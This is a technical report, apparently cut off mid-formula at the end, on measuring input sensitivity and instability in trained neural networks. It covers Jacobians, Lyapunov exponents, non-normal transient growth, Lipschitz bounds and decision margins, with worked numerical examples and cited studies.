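# Monitoring trained neural networks for the balance between input sensitivity and instability

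## Input sensitivity, instability and why they rise together

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and passes the total through a fixed curve. Training sets the weights using examples, and they normally stay fixed afterwards, while people use the network to classify images, translate text or steer a robot.

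Input sensitivity is how much a network's output or internal state changes when its input changes slightly. Instability is the tendency of a small disturbance to grow as it passes through time steps, layers or repeated use of the network. A useful network has to respond to differences in its input, since a classifier that returned the same answer for every picture would be worthless. But the properties that make a network responsive can also amplify irrelevant differences, such as sensor noise, rounding error or a trivial change of wording. In many networks, raising input sensitivity very far also raises instability.

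### A map, or a state that moves

The simplest trained network maps an input u to an output y = f(u). For a classifier of handwritten digits, u might hold the brightness of 784 pixels and y a score for each of the ten digits.

Recurrent networks carry an internal state x from one time step to the next and update it as new input u arrives: x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t)). *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues, 2020) analyses the textbook version, x(t+1) = φ(V x(t) + U u(t) + b). The matrix V connects the state to itself, the matrix U brings in the input, b is a constant, and φ is a function such as the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens out for large values.

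A language model fits both descriptions. It maps a text to probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the chosen token then becomes part of the next input. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) treats the model's layers as one kind of time step and the generated tokens as another, both with the weights held fixed. Training is a third process, in which the weights change. It has its own instabilities, and *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) applies much of the same mathematics to disturbances of the weights. This report covers the trained network in use.

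### Four quantities

The Jacobian is a table of slopes. Its entry in row i and column j is

Jᵢⱼ = ∂yᵢ/∂uⱼ,

the rate at which output coordinate i changes with input coordinate j. For a small change Δu of the input, the output changes by about J Δu. The table holds only at the point where someone computed it. A single unit y = tanh(4u) has slope 4 at u = 0 and slope 0.005 at u = 1, where the curve has gone flat, so one reading of the Jacobian says little about the network elsewhere.

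Singular values turn the table into amounts of stretching. If one feeds in every tiny change of length one, the resulting output changes form an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of its half-axes. The largest is the spectral norm,

‖J‖ = max ‖J Δu‖ / ‖Δu‖,

the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks* (2026) uses the Jacobian of a layered network in this way, to find the input direction in which the output changes most.

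A matrix J has an eigenvalue μ if it only scales some nonzero vector v by μ, so that J v = μ v. Eigenvalues are defined only when the input and output are in the same space, as they are when a network updates its state. A Jacobian from 784 pixels to ten scores has singular values but no eigenvalues. A fixed point is a state that the update maps to itself. The usual test of its stability is whether every eigenvalue of the state Jacobian there lies inside the unit circle, that is, has absolute value below one. If so, nearby states eventually return to the fixed point.

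Most networks in use never rest, because new input keeps arriving and the Jacobian changes with it. The Lyapunov exponent handles this case by multiplying the Jacobians along the way:

λ = lim (1/t) ln ‖J(t) ··· J(2) J(1)‖, as t grows without bound.

*Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (Engelken, Wolf and Abbott, 2020) describes the Lyapunov exponent, λ, as the average exponential rate at which nearby states separate or converge. Tiny disturbances grow when λ is positive and die away when it is negative. Averaging over a fixed number of steps K, instead of taking the limit, gives the finite-time Lyapunov exponent. Farid notes that a disturbance of size δ reaches size one after about ln(1/δ)/λ steps. At a rate of 0.1 per step, an error of one part in a million takes about 138 steps to reach size one. The boundary where λ is near zero is called the edge of chaos, and researchers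 have long disagreed about whether networks compute best there.

### Response to the input and response of the state

A recurrent network can react strongly to its input and still lose every trace of a disturbance to its state. Vogt and colleagues show this by simulating a network from ten different starting states under each of two input sequences. When the largest Lyapunov exponent is negative, the ten runs under one input sequence converge to a single path, which depends on the input but not on the starting state. When the exponent is positive, runs that receive identical input stay apart.

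The two responses have separate formulas. The state Jacobian J(t) = ∂x(t+1)/∂x(t) carries a disturbance of the state forward by one step. A second matrix, B(t) = ∂x(t+1)/∂u(t), tells how the newest input enters. In the textbook network, J contains the weights V and B contains the weights U, each row multiplied by the local slope of φ. The effect of an input on the state k steps after it has entered is then

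J(t+k) ··· J(t+1) B(t).

Every factor except the last, B, is a state Jacobian. A designer can therefore make a network that responds only to the current input as sensitive as they like by changing B alone. If the network must also respond to earlier inputs, their effects pass through the same product of state Jacobians as any stray disturbance, so whatever preserves the signal also preserves the disturbance.

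### One unit with a memory

The simplest example has one unit, x(t+1) = w x(t) + u, with w between 0 and 1. Its state Jacobian is w, and its Lyapunov exponent is ln w. Under a constant input u, the state settles where x = w x + u, so x = u/(1 − w). Adding up what remains of each past input gives the same result, u(1 + w + w² + w³ + …) = u/(1 − w).

| w | Steady state under constant input 1 | Lyapunov exponent | Steps until a disturbance halves | Spread of the state under random input of spread 1 |
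|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.69 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −0.11 | 7 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | −0.01 | 69 | 7.1 |

The unit becomes fifty times as responsive from the top row to the bottom, while its stability margin shrinks from 0.69 to 0.01. Near the limit, the steady response is roughly one divided by the exponent's distance from zero. A monitor that measured only the response would show steady improvement until the unit became unstable.

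The last column shows why the added sensitivity can be worth the added instability. Noise that is independent from step to step partly cancels, so when w = 0.99 its spread grows only sevenfold, while a constant signal grows a hundredfold. A constant error also grows a hundredfold, so a sensor that reads 0.01 too high shifts the state by 1.

Errors in the weight have an even larger effect, because the slope of the steady state with respect to w is u/(1 − w)², which is 4, 100 and 10,000 for the three rows. Moving w from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the response. Rounding w to one decimal place gives 1.0, and the state then climbs for as long as the input lasts. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, describe the same effect as an obstacle to training, with the hidden state growing more sensitive to the recurrent weights as their eigenvalue nears one, even while the dynamics remain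 stable. The same algebra applies when a trained network's weights are stored with fewer digits.

Trained networks operate close to this limit. *Learning infinite context windows in recurrent architectures via spatial neural computing* (2026) reports state Jacobians for a recurrent network that reads digit images one pixel at a time in scrambled order. Over 783 steps, the size of the accumulated Jacobian changed by about 6%, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.00008 per step. By that measure, a disturbance at the first pixel is nearly as large at the last.

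The two quantities are strongly linked but do not always rise together. If the input to this linear unit is b·u, increasing b raises the unit's response proportionally but leaves ln w unchanged. In a network with a curved φ, the two are harder to separate because stronger input also moves the units to flatter or steeper parts of the curve, which changes J.

### Growth that eigenvalues miss

One unit can amplify only by holding on to what it has. Two units can do something else. Take the state Jacobian

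J = [ 0.9  5 ; 0  0.9 ],

with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9). Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so the eigenvalue test finds a stable network in which disturbances die away by a tenth per step. In the long run they do. But the second unit feeds the first with weight 5, and a disturbance (0, 1) turns after t steps into

( 5t · 0.9^(t−1), 0.9^t ).

The factor t grows before the factor 0.9^(t−1) overtakes it.

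| Steps | Size of the disturbance | Size if 5 were 0 | Finite-time Lyapunov exponent of J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 0.90 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 19.4 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 13.5 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 55 | 0.93 | 0.003 | −0.001 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.00003 | −0.04 |

The disturbance peaks at about nineteen times its original size near step 10 and does not fall below its original size until step 55. A disturbance (1, 0) of the same length only shrinks. Neither the eigenvalues nor the long-run exponent, ln 0.9 = −0.11, reflects this temporary growth, but the finite-time exponent over ten steps does.

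Matrices that allow this are non-normal, meaning that their eigenvectors are not at right angles to one another. A small vector can then be made of two large components that nearly cancel, and when those components change at different rates, they stop cancelling. (The matrix above is an extreme case, in which the two eigenvectors have merged into one.) Kerg, Goyette and colleagues (2019) state in *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* that a normal and a non-normal matrix with identical eigenvalues propagate an input equivalently in the long term but can differ greatly in the short term.

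Non-normality does not guarantee growth. Bondanelli and Ostojic (2018), in *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks*, prove this for linear networks in continuous time and give an exact criterion based on the symmetric part of the connection matrix. Large random networks are stable only when the connection strength g is below 1, and they amplify disturbances only when g is above about 0.71, although the matrix is non-normal at every strength. With discrete steps and a constant Jacobian, the corresponding criterion is whether the Jacobian's spectral norm exceeds one. If the 5 above is replaced by any number up to 0.19, no disturbance grows.

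The classic warning against judging stability by eigenvalues comes from the study of fluids. *Hydrodynamic Stability Without Eigenvalues* (Trefethen, Trefethen and colleagues, 1993) examines the flow between two flat plates. Eigenvalue analysis predicts that this flow becomes unstable at a Reynolds number (a scaled measure of speed) of 5,772, but in the laboratory it turns turbulent at around 1,000. The paper's calculations show that small disturbances can grow by factors on the order of 100,000 even though every eigenmode decays.

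Trained networks have the same property. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact layer Jacobians for three language models. On an index that is 0 for a normal matrix, the layers of Llama 3.1 8B run from 0.91 near the input to 0.47 near the output. In OLMo 3 7B, for which early checkpoints exist, nearly all layers are close to symmetric before training, so much of their non-normality comes from training. They also scaled the non-normal part of each Jacobian up from zero while keeping every eigenvalue fixed. The size of the combined Jacobian rose by several orders of magnitude, which a monitor tracking those eigenvalues would not have detected.

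When changing input makes the Jacobian differ from step to step, the eigenvalues of single steps can fail even as a guide to the long run. Suppose the Jacobian has rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) at one step, and rows (0, 0) and (2, 0) at the next. All the eigenvalues of both matrices are zero, but if the two alternate in that order, a disturbance starting at (0, 1) doubles at every step. One therefore has to multiply the Jacobians together before measuring anything.

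Pervez and Locatello (2026), in *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts*, tried to reduce transient growth in networks that simulate physical systems and feed each prediction back as the next input. They added training penalties for non-normal Jacobians and for consecutive Jacobians that do not commute. On a wave equation, a penalised network was slightly less accurate at very short range and more accurate at long range. Both penalties also shrink when the whole Jacobian shrinks, so the improvement alone does not show that reducing non-normality caused it. Transient growth is not always a fault, since Kerg and colleagues found that non-normal connections emerge from training on tasks that require more than storing information.

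The one-unit and two-unit examples correspond to two mechanisms that *Nonnormal amplification in random balanced neuronal networks* (Hennequin, Vogels and Gerstner, 2012) separates in models of the cortex. Eigenvalues near the stability limit produce large, slow fluctuations, while non-normality produces large, fast excursions along particular directions. Random networks showed very little fast amplification unless they also slowed down, and strong amplification without slowing required structured connections. Training can supply such structure, which is a reason not to treat slow recovery as the only sign of high amplification.

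### Too little response and too much

A network that responds too weakly to its input treats different situations alike. A review classifier that gave almost the same score to "the film was good" and "the film was not good" would have this defect, however stable its arithmetic. Language models show a version of it when they get stuck repeating text. In one run by Farid, the small model GPT-2, sampled with little randomness, entered two loops of repeated text and stayed in each for more than a hundred tokens before the randomness in token choice freed it. With much more randomness the text becomes incoherent, and for GPT-2 the usable range between repetition and incoherence is narrow.

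Too much amplification can make a network's behavior look arbitrary. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) tested two robot-control models that act on camera images and a written instruction. Changing "plate" to "dish" lowered one model's success rate by 19 percentage points and the other's by 56. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised success by 44 points. These examples come from a deliberate search for wording changes that shift the success rate, so they show how large the effect can get but are weaker evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

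The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect in such cases. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a rewrite that preserves the task can turn a language model's correct answer into a failure, while a larger internal change can leave the answer intact. The two-unit matrix is a small example of this mismatch, since a disturbance of (0, 1) grows nineteenfold while one of (1, 0) fades. Testing with a few random disturbances may miss the direction that matters, especially in a network with thousands of dimensions.

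To monitor a network, an operator first chooses whether to disturb the input, the internal state, or the last digits of the arithmetic. The operator then takes the measurement and records the size of the disturbance and the number of steps, because the same matrix gives an exponent of 0.30 over ten steps and −0.04 over a hundred. The result must be compared with a healthy range, which depends on the task. A network that must retain an early input needs an exponent nearer zero than one that reacts only to the present input. Once the range is set, the operator can repeat the measurement on the deployed network and watch for values outside it.

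## Measuring how strongly an output responds to its input

The Jacobian of a digit classifier with 784 input pixels and ten output scores has 7,840 entries. For a classifier that sorts 224 by 224 colour photographs into a thousand classes, it has about 150 million, and their values change with every photograph. Testers therefore rarely compute the full matrix. Instead, they compute its effect on a few chosen vectors and estimate its magnitude from the results.

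The running example is a digit classifier whose Jacobian at a particular picture has one singular value of 8 and nine of 1. A change of length 1 to that picture can move the scores by as much as 8, but most changes of that length move them far less.

### Procedures in order of cost

Finite differences are the cheapest. The tester runs the network on the input u and again on u + εv, where v is a direction of length one and ε is a small step. The slope along v is about

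‖f(u + εv) − f(u)‖ / ε.

Each further direction requires one more run. Since the method needs only inputs and outputs, it also works on a commercial model whose weights are secret, but its accuracy depends on the step size. For the unit y = tanh(4u), whose slope at u = 0 is 4, a step of 0.01 gives an estimate of 3.998, but a step of 0.5 gives 1.93 because the curve has begun to flatten. If the step is too small, rounding error obscures the difference between the outputs.

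A Jacobian-vector product, Jv, gives the slope along v without requiring a step size. Automatic differentiation software carries v through the network alongside the input, multiplying it at each layer by the weights and by the local slopes of the units. Each layer then does two matrix multiplications instead of one, so the whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes. The result still covers only one direction, so the method suits a tester who already knows which change matters, such as a brighter picture or the direction in which deployed inputs are drifting.

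The same software can also work backwards from the output to compute a reverse product Jᵀw, the gradient of the scores' weighted sum, with weights w, with respect to every input. This requires a forward pass, a backward pass through the layers, and enough memory to store each layer's activity. Computing the digit classifier's complete Jacobian takes 10 reverse products, compared with 784 forward products.

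Random probes measure the average response. The Frobenius norm of the Jacobian is the square root of the sum of its squared entries,

‖J‖_F = √(Σ Jᵢⱼ²).

If the entries of v are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one, the average of ‖Jv‖² equals ‖J‖_F², because the cross terms average to zero. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) use this identity in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* to interpret the Frobenius norm as the response to small random noise. With m normally distributed probes, the typical relative error in the squared norm is at most √(2/m). Fifty probes take about a hundred forward passes and estimate the norm itself to within roughly 10%.

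In the running example the Frobenius norm is √(64 + 9), or 8.5. A random disturbance of length one spreads over all 784 dimensions, so its typical effect is 8.5/√784 = 0.31. The worst disturbance of the same length has an effect 26 times as large.

Power iteration finds this worst case, the spectral norm. It starts from a random v, computes Jv with a forward product, feeds the result into a reverse product to get JᵀJv, rescales that vector to length one and repeats. Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of its singular value, so the direction with the largest singular value soon dominates. In the example, a start vector with equal parts in all directions gives ‖Jv‖ = 0.31, and one round raises it to 7.99. Each round takes about as much compute as four forward passes. The estimate approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early understates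 the worst case. When the top two singular values are nearly equal, the direction takes longer to find, but the norm estimate is hardly affected.

| Procedure | Approximate cost in forward passes | Response measured |
|---|---|---|
| Finite difference | 1 per direction, plus 1 for the undisturbed input | One direction |
| Jacobian-vector product | 2 per direction | One direction, exact slope |
| Reverse product | 2 per weighting of the outputs | Worst case for one score or score difference |
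| m random probes | 2m | Average over directions |
| k rounds of power iteration | 4k | Worst direction |

All these measurements depend on units. Storing pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255 makes every slope 255 times as large, even though the network treats each picture the same way. A sensitivity figure therefore needs to be reported with its input scale and the output it refers to, because scores and the probabilities computed from them have different Jacobians.

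### A cap on the response at every input

A Jacobian reading is local, and some users need a guarantee for all inputs. The Lipschitz constant of a network is the smallest number L for which

‖f(u₁) − f(u₂)‖ ≤ L ‖u₁ − u₂‖

holds for every pair of inputs. If only inputs within some ball count, L is a local Lipschitz constant, and *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) expresses it through the spectral norm of the Jacobian inside the ball. The highest of many sampled readings gives a lower limit on L, since an untested input may be worse. A method named CLEVER fits a statistical distribution of extreme values to such samples in order to guess the maximum. According to *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), its estimates are often tight but do not provide formal certificates.

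Computing L exactly is NP-hard, as Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, point out, so researchers look for upper bounds instead. The simplest follows from the rule that a chain of steps can stretch a vector by no more than the product of the individual stretches. If the slopes of the units never exceed one, then

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ ··· ‖W_k‖,

where W₁ to W_k are the weight matrices and the bars denote spectral norms. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the formal derivation. Power iteration on each matrix separately makes the bound cheap even for large networks.

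The bound can be far too high because the layers may stretch different directions. Suppose the first layer is diag(10, 0.1), which multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the second layer is diag(0.1, 10). Each has a spectral norm of 10, so the bound is 100. But together they return every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs in a row, the bound is 10²⁰ and the true constant is still 1.

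The problem remains with ReLU, a common activation function. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. Putting it between the two layers above gives a network that computes plain ReLU, again with a constant of 1 and a bound of 100. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, prove that any ReLU network has an exactly equivalent version with an arbitrarily large product bound. They cite published cases in which the bound was too high by factors from 10² to more than 10²⁰.

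The output's sensitivity also depends on the biases, the constants added inside the units, which the product does not include. Suppose ten tanh units receive the same number and the network adds up their outputs. If all ten switch from negative to positive at the same input, the sum has a slope of 10 there. If they switch at widely separated inputs, the slope never rises much above 1. The weight matrices, and therefore the bound of 10, are the same in both cases.

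Better bounds use the fact that ReLU and tanh have slopes between 0 and 1, so they never reverse the sign of a change. Kuang and colleagues illustrate the gain with φ(μu) − φ(λu), where μ > λ > 0. If slopes could be anywhere from −1 to 1, the two terms could combine to a slope of μ + λ, but with slopes from 0 to 1 the total never exceeds μ. LipSDP, a method from 2019, builds this into an optimisation problem. For a network with one hidden layer, a solver looks for the smallest γ such that the matrix with block rows

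(I, −W₁ᵀΛ, 0)
(−ΛW₁, 2Λ, −W₂ᵀ)
(0, −W₂, γI)

has no negative eigenvalue. The solver may choose any diagonal matrix Λ with nonnegative entries, and the network's Lipschitz constant is then at most √γ. For the two diagonal layers with ReLU between them, Λ = diag(0.01, 100) allows γ = 1, which recovers the true constant.

The matrix gains a block with every layer, and the solving time rises steeply. Newer methods split the problem into a sequence of smaller ones. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), one of these methods, ECLipsE, gives bounds nearly as tight as LipSDP's. A variant called ECLipsE-Fast replaces the solver with explicit formulas. Syed and Hu improved those formulas and lowered the bound for a three-layer digit classifier with 100 units per layer from 18.79 to 17.32.

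For small trained networks, the simple product is not an extremely loose bound. On another three-layer digit classifier of the same width, Kuang and colleagues obtained a product bound of 26.78 and an ECLipsE bound of 17.88, though ECLipsE took almost five minutes. They also rescaled the units, as in the diagonal example, to make the product as small as possible without changing the function. This reduced the product bound to 21.94 in 31 seconds, so bad scaling explained over half of the difference between the product and ECLipsE.

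Depth greatly widens the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) tested a synthetic network with 30 layers of 128 units. The product of layer norms, an upper bound, was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the gradient norm at the test input was 0.0015. The gradient norm is only a lower bound on the constant for a wider region, but the upper bound is about twenty trillion times larger, so a user can infer very little about the constant from the two.

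Their own method narrows the gap by bounding the response only within a ball around one input, rather than over all inputs. It computes, layer by layer, the range of values that can reach each unit. If a unit cannot switch within its range, its slope is known, and the method uses that slope instead of the interval from 0 to 1. For the 30-layer network, the certified bound fell by many orders of magnitude as the ball shrank. The bound from their most precise version dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25 and approached the gradient norm for smaller balls. Their local bounds were up to a billion times tighter than those from a split-up LipSDP, partly because bounding the response near one input is an easier problem.

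Language models may have no global bound. Self-attention, the operation that lets each token in a transformer draw on the others, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, because its slope can grow without limit as the inputs grow. For inputs of limited size, *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) cites a bound that grows with the square root of the number of tokens.

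In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified the transformer so that it has a Lipschitz bound, and limited the weights throughout training. A version with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted 21% of next tokens correctly on internet text. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. Yet across 393,000 tokens, no activation in that network exceeded 160, compared with a maximum of 148,480 in the ordinary model. The bound was far from anything the network did in practice. For models of this kind, a global bound currently offers no useful guarantee, so local measurements are the practical choice.

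### Distance to a changed decision

How fragile a decision is depends on both how fast the scores change with the input and how far they must change to alter the decision. A large gradient alone does not make a decision fragile. For example, doubling every score doubles every gradient but changes no decision.

Let g(u) be the highest score minus the second highest. This difference is the margin, and the classifier changes its answer when g reaches zero. Moving straight against the gradient by a distance r lowers g by about r‖∇g‖, so the linear estimate of the distance to a changed decision is

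r ≈ g(u) / ‖∇g(u)‖.

With a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 8, the estimated distance is 0.25. If the gradient is spread evenly over 784 pixels, a change of this size alters each pixel by less than 0.01. Computing the gradient takes one reverse product, with a weight of 1 on the leading score and −1 on the runner-up's. Repeating the calculation for the other classes is useful because the runner-up is not always the closest. A third-placed class with a margin of 3 and a gradient norm of 20 has an estimated distance of only 0.15.

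The estimate treats the score difference as a straight line, which is reasonable close to the boundary but can fail badly far from it. If the decision is the sign of the earlier unit tanh(4u), the boundary lies at u = 0. At u = 0.1, the estimate is 0.11, close to the true distance of 0.1. At u = 1, the curve is almost flat, and dividing 0.999 by the slope of 0.0054 gives an estimate of 186, although the true distance is 1. The estimate can also be too small. If g = 1.5 + tanh(4u), the estimate at u = 0 is 0.375, but the decision never changes because g never falls below 0.5.

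Probabilities also flatten out when a classifier is confident, so the scores before they are converted to probabilities are a safer choice for g. If the limit is on the change to each pixel instead of the total length of the change, the right divisor is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. The formula has no direct meaning for text, since a word cannot move by 0.25 towards another word. Swapping "plate" for "dish" is a jump, and the local slope may not predict its effect.

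A Lipschitz bound turns the estimate into a guarantee. If L is an upper bound for all scores within a radius ε of the input, no change smaller than

g(u) / (√2 L)

can alter the decision, provided that this figure is no larger than ε. If it is larger, the guarantee stops at ε. The factor √2 appears because the margin is the difference of two scores. Xu and Sivaranjani computed such guarantees for a digit classifier whose product bound was 236. With a margin of 2, that bound guarantees a distance of only 0.006. Their local bounds raised the average guaranteed distance by a factor of 6.14.

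The true distance lies between the guaranteed distance and the length of the shortest change that an attacker has found. If the linear estimate falls outside this interval, the tester knows it is wrong. A user can also measure the full range of outputs over a region instead of only a slope. In *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2018) let each input coordinate vary within a limit, enclose all reachable outputs in a box, and use the box's volume as the sensitivity. Their quick approximation ran on a laptop for networks of up to a few thousand units, while a precise solver could take hours. Because the volume is the product of the output ranges, it can be small when one output barely changes, even if the others change a lot.

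### Stretching per layer

In a layered network, the finite-time Lyapunov exponent averages over layers instead of time steps,

λ = (1/L) ln ‖J‖,

where L is now the number of layers and J is the Jacobian from the input to layer L. A stretch of 20 over 10 layers gives ln(20)/10 = 0.30. The same stretch over 20 layers gives 0.15, so two networks with equal exponents can differ greatly in their total response. Anyone comparing networks of different depth should look at Lλ as well.

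Computing the exponent for many inputs shows where a network is most sensitive. In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) trained tanh networks to tell apart points inside and outside a circle, using 40,000 points and reaching at least 98% accuracy. In narrow, deep networks, high exponents formed a ridge along the circle, where a good classifier has to be sensitive because a small step across the boundary must change the answer. As they added layers, the total stretch on the ridge levelled off at about the amount needed to separate neighbouring points of opposite class, so the exponent fell with depth.

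They then trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 units on the MNIST handwritten digits, to an accuracy of 98.88%. Exponents were small or negative for typical digits and larger between the clusters. The error rate on test images rose with the exponent, and so did the uncertainty of an ensemble of ten networks with the same layout. Along a path of small changes that turned a 9 into a 4, the exponent started low, rose near the boundary between the two digits and fell again beyond it. A monitor could use a high exponent as a sign that an input lies near a boundary, without knowing the correct answer.

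This sign weakens in wide networks. As Storm and colleagues added units per layer, the ridges faded and the stretch became nearly the same at every input. A wide hidden layer, even with random weights, can spread the inputs out so well that the output layer alone separates the classes, so a flat map of exponents does not mean all inputs are equally safe. An average over inputs can also mislead in a narrow network. After training, the exponents centred on zero because positive and negative values balanced.

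*Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (Kuehn and Wöhrer, 2026) uses the exponent both to examine networks and to change them. The networks are neural ODEs, in which the state x changes continuously according to a learned rule, dx/dt = f(θ(t), x). Taking steps of size one turns such a network into an ordinary residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to the state. The exponent λ(t, u) averages over the time t instead of over layers.

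The paper links the exponent to adversarial vulnerability, the risk that an attacker can flip a decision with a tiny, well-chosen change to the input. The exponent is the growth rate of the worst such change, as long as the change is small enough for the linear approximation to hold.

The experiments used 4,000 points in the shape of two interlocking moons and ran the state from time 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. Two quite different designs, one with a fixed rule of motion and one that switched between five rules, both produced ridges close to their decision boundaries. Most of the work of untangling the moons happened early. Kuehn and Wöhrer therefore added a penalty to the training loss,

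γ · average of max{λ(T₁, u), δ},

with δ = 0.05, so that training pushes down only exponents above 0.05 during the time up to T₁.

Penalising the full interval achieved little. In the fixed-rule network the motion became weaker, but the final linear layer, which the exponent doesn't include, compensated by magnifying the result. Penalising only the early part, up to T₁ = 2 with γ = 2, widened the strip of uncertain predictions around the boundary and removed the ridge near the centre, and the network still separated the two classes. A penalty up to T₁ = 6 with γ = 20 had a similar effect in the other design. Penalising only the early part also takes less computation. Training has to differentiate the Jacobian a second time, and the computation for this grows with the square of T₁, so stopping at 2 instead of 10 reduces it by a factor of 25.

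The evidence that this makes networks more robust consists of plots for two-dimensional data, without attack success rates. A wider uncertain strip means fewer confident mistakes and may make suspicious inputs there easier for a monitor to flag. Widening the strip does not by itself move the boundary away from the data. If the margin and its gradient shrink by the same factor, their ratio stays the same, and an attacker has to change the input by as much as before.

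### Sensitivity and accuracy on new data

Interest in Jacobian norms grew partly because researchers hoped the norms would indicate how well a network handles unseen examples. Novak and colleagues carried out the large early study of this question in 2018. They measured the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities, averaged it over test images, and compared it with the generalization gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. Computing the norm does not require correct labels.

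The main experiment covered 335,671 fully connected networks with random combinations of width, depth, activation function and training method. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the analysis used 2,160 networks that classified every training image correctly. Networks with lower Jacobian norms had smaller gaps between training and test accuracy, and this pattern held on all four image datasets tested. In comparisons of networks that differed in a single choice, training on correct instead of random labels, adding shifted and mirrored images, using ReLU, and updating the weights after small batches each reduced both the norm and the gap.

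The study also showed that measured sensitivity depends strongly on which inputs the tester chooses. Novak and colleagues trained 20-layer networks on handwritten digits and measured the norm along closed curves through the space of possible images. Sensitivity dropped sharply wherever a curve passed near a training image and stayed roughly constant along curves through random noise. A tester who uses random noise because real data are hard to get would therefore measure the network's sensitivity to inputs it never receives in practice.

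The norm was a less reliable guide for single images. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. Novak and colleagues traced this to the step that turns scores into probabilities. If p is the probability assigned to the correct class, the sensitivity of that probability is roughly proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at both p = 0.999 and p = 0.001, so sensitivity can be as low for a confidently wrong answer as for a confidently right one.

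The digit experiment by Storm and colleagues supports the link between sensitivity and error at individual inputs, using a Jacobian computed before the network converts its outputs to probabilities. Its results for wide networks suggest a limit to this measure, because a sensitivity that hardly varies between inputs cannot show which ones the network is more likely to get wrong.

More recent experiments also show that networks of equal accuracy can differ widely in sensitivity. Newhouse and colleagues trained two networks that both classified about 45% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. When they attacked 2,000 test images, the network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as the allowed change to each image grew. Xu and Sivaranjani compared two digit classifiers with at least 98% accuracy, one of them trained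 with a penalty on its Jacobian. At every radius from 1/256 to 1/2, the penalised network had lower local bounds and failed less often under attack.

Each of these comparisons involves a single pair of networks, one of which was deliberately trained to be less sensitive. They support using sensitivity to judge robustness among equally accurate networks more than using it as a substitute for accuracy. Novak and colleagues restricted their conclusion to image classification, where a small change to a picture should rarely change its label. They named weather forecasting as a task where that assumption may not hold. In such a task, a low Jacobian norm could mean that the network does not respond to differences that should change its output.

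## Measuring instability in networks with a recurrent state

A recurrent network with N state variables has N Lyapunov exponents, which together form its Lyapunov spectrum. The exponents below the largest show in how many other directions perturbations grow or fade only slowly. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) notes that using the largest exponent alone reduces the spectrum to a single number.

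### The QR algorithm

Engelken and colleagues and Vogt and colleagues both compute the spectrum with a standard procedure:

1. Choose input sequences of the kind the network receives in use. Vogt and colleagues took theirs from the test set.
2. Run the network for a warm-up period and discard it, so that the state reaches its usual range.
3. Take m directions of length one at right angles to each other and write them as the columns of a matrix Q.
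4. At each step, compute the state Jacobian J(t) and multiply Q by it.
5. Split the result into a new Q, whose columns again have length one and stand at right angles, and an upper triangular matrix R with positive diagonal entries. This is the QR decomposition.
6. Add the logarithm of each diagonal entry of R to a running total. After T steps, divide by T:

λᵢ = (1/T) Σ ln Rᵢᵢ(t).

The first diagonal entry, R₁₁, is the factor by which the first direction has stretched. R₂₂ is the length of the second direction after removing the part that now lies along the first, and so on. The product of the diagonal entries is the factor by which the volume of the small box spanned by the directions has grown.

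Without step 5 the box collapses, because its sides all turn towards the direction with the largest exponent (*Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data*, 2026). Suppose disturbances are multiplied by 0.9 per step in one direction and by 0.3 in another. The angle between two tracked directions then shrinks about threefold per step. After 34 steps the two directions differ by roughly one part in 10¹⁶, which double-precision arithmetic cannot resolve, so the second exponent can no longer be computed.

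The decomposition isn't necessary at every step. Engelken and colleagues give a suitable interval of about

ln κ / (λ₁ − λₘ),

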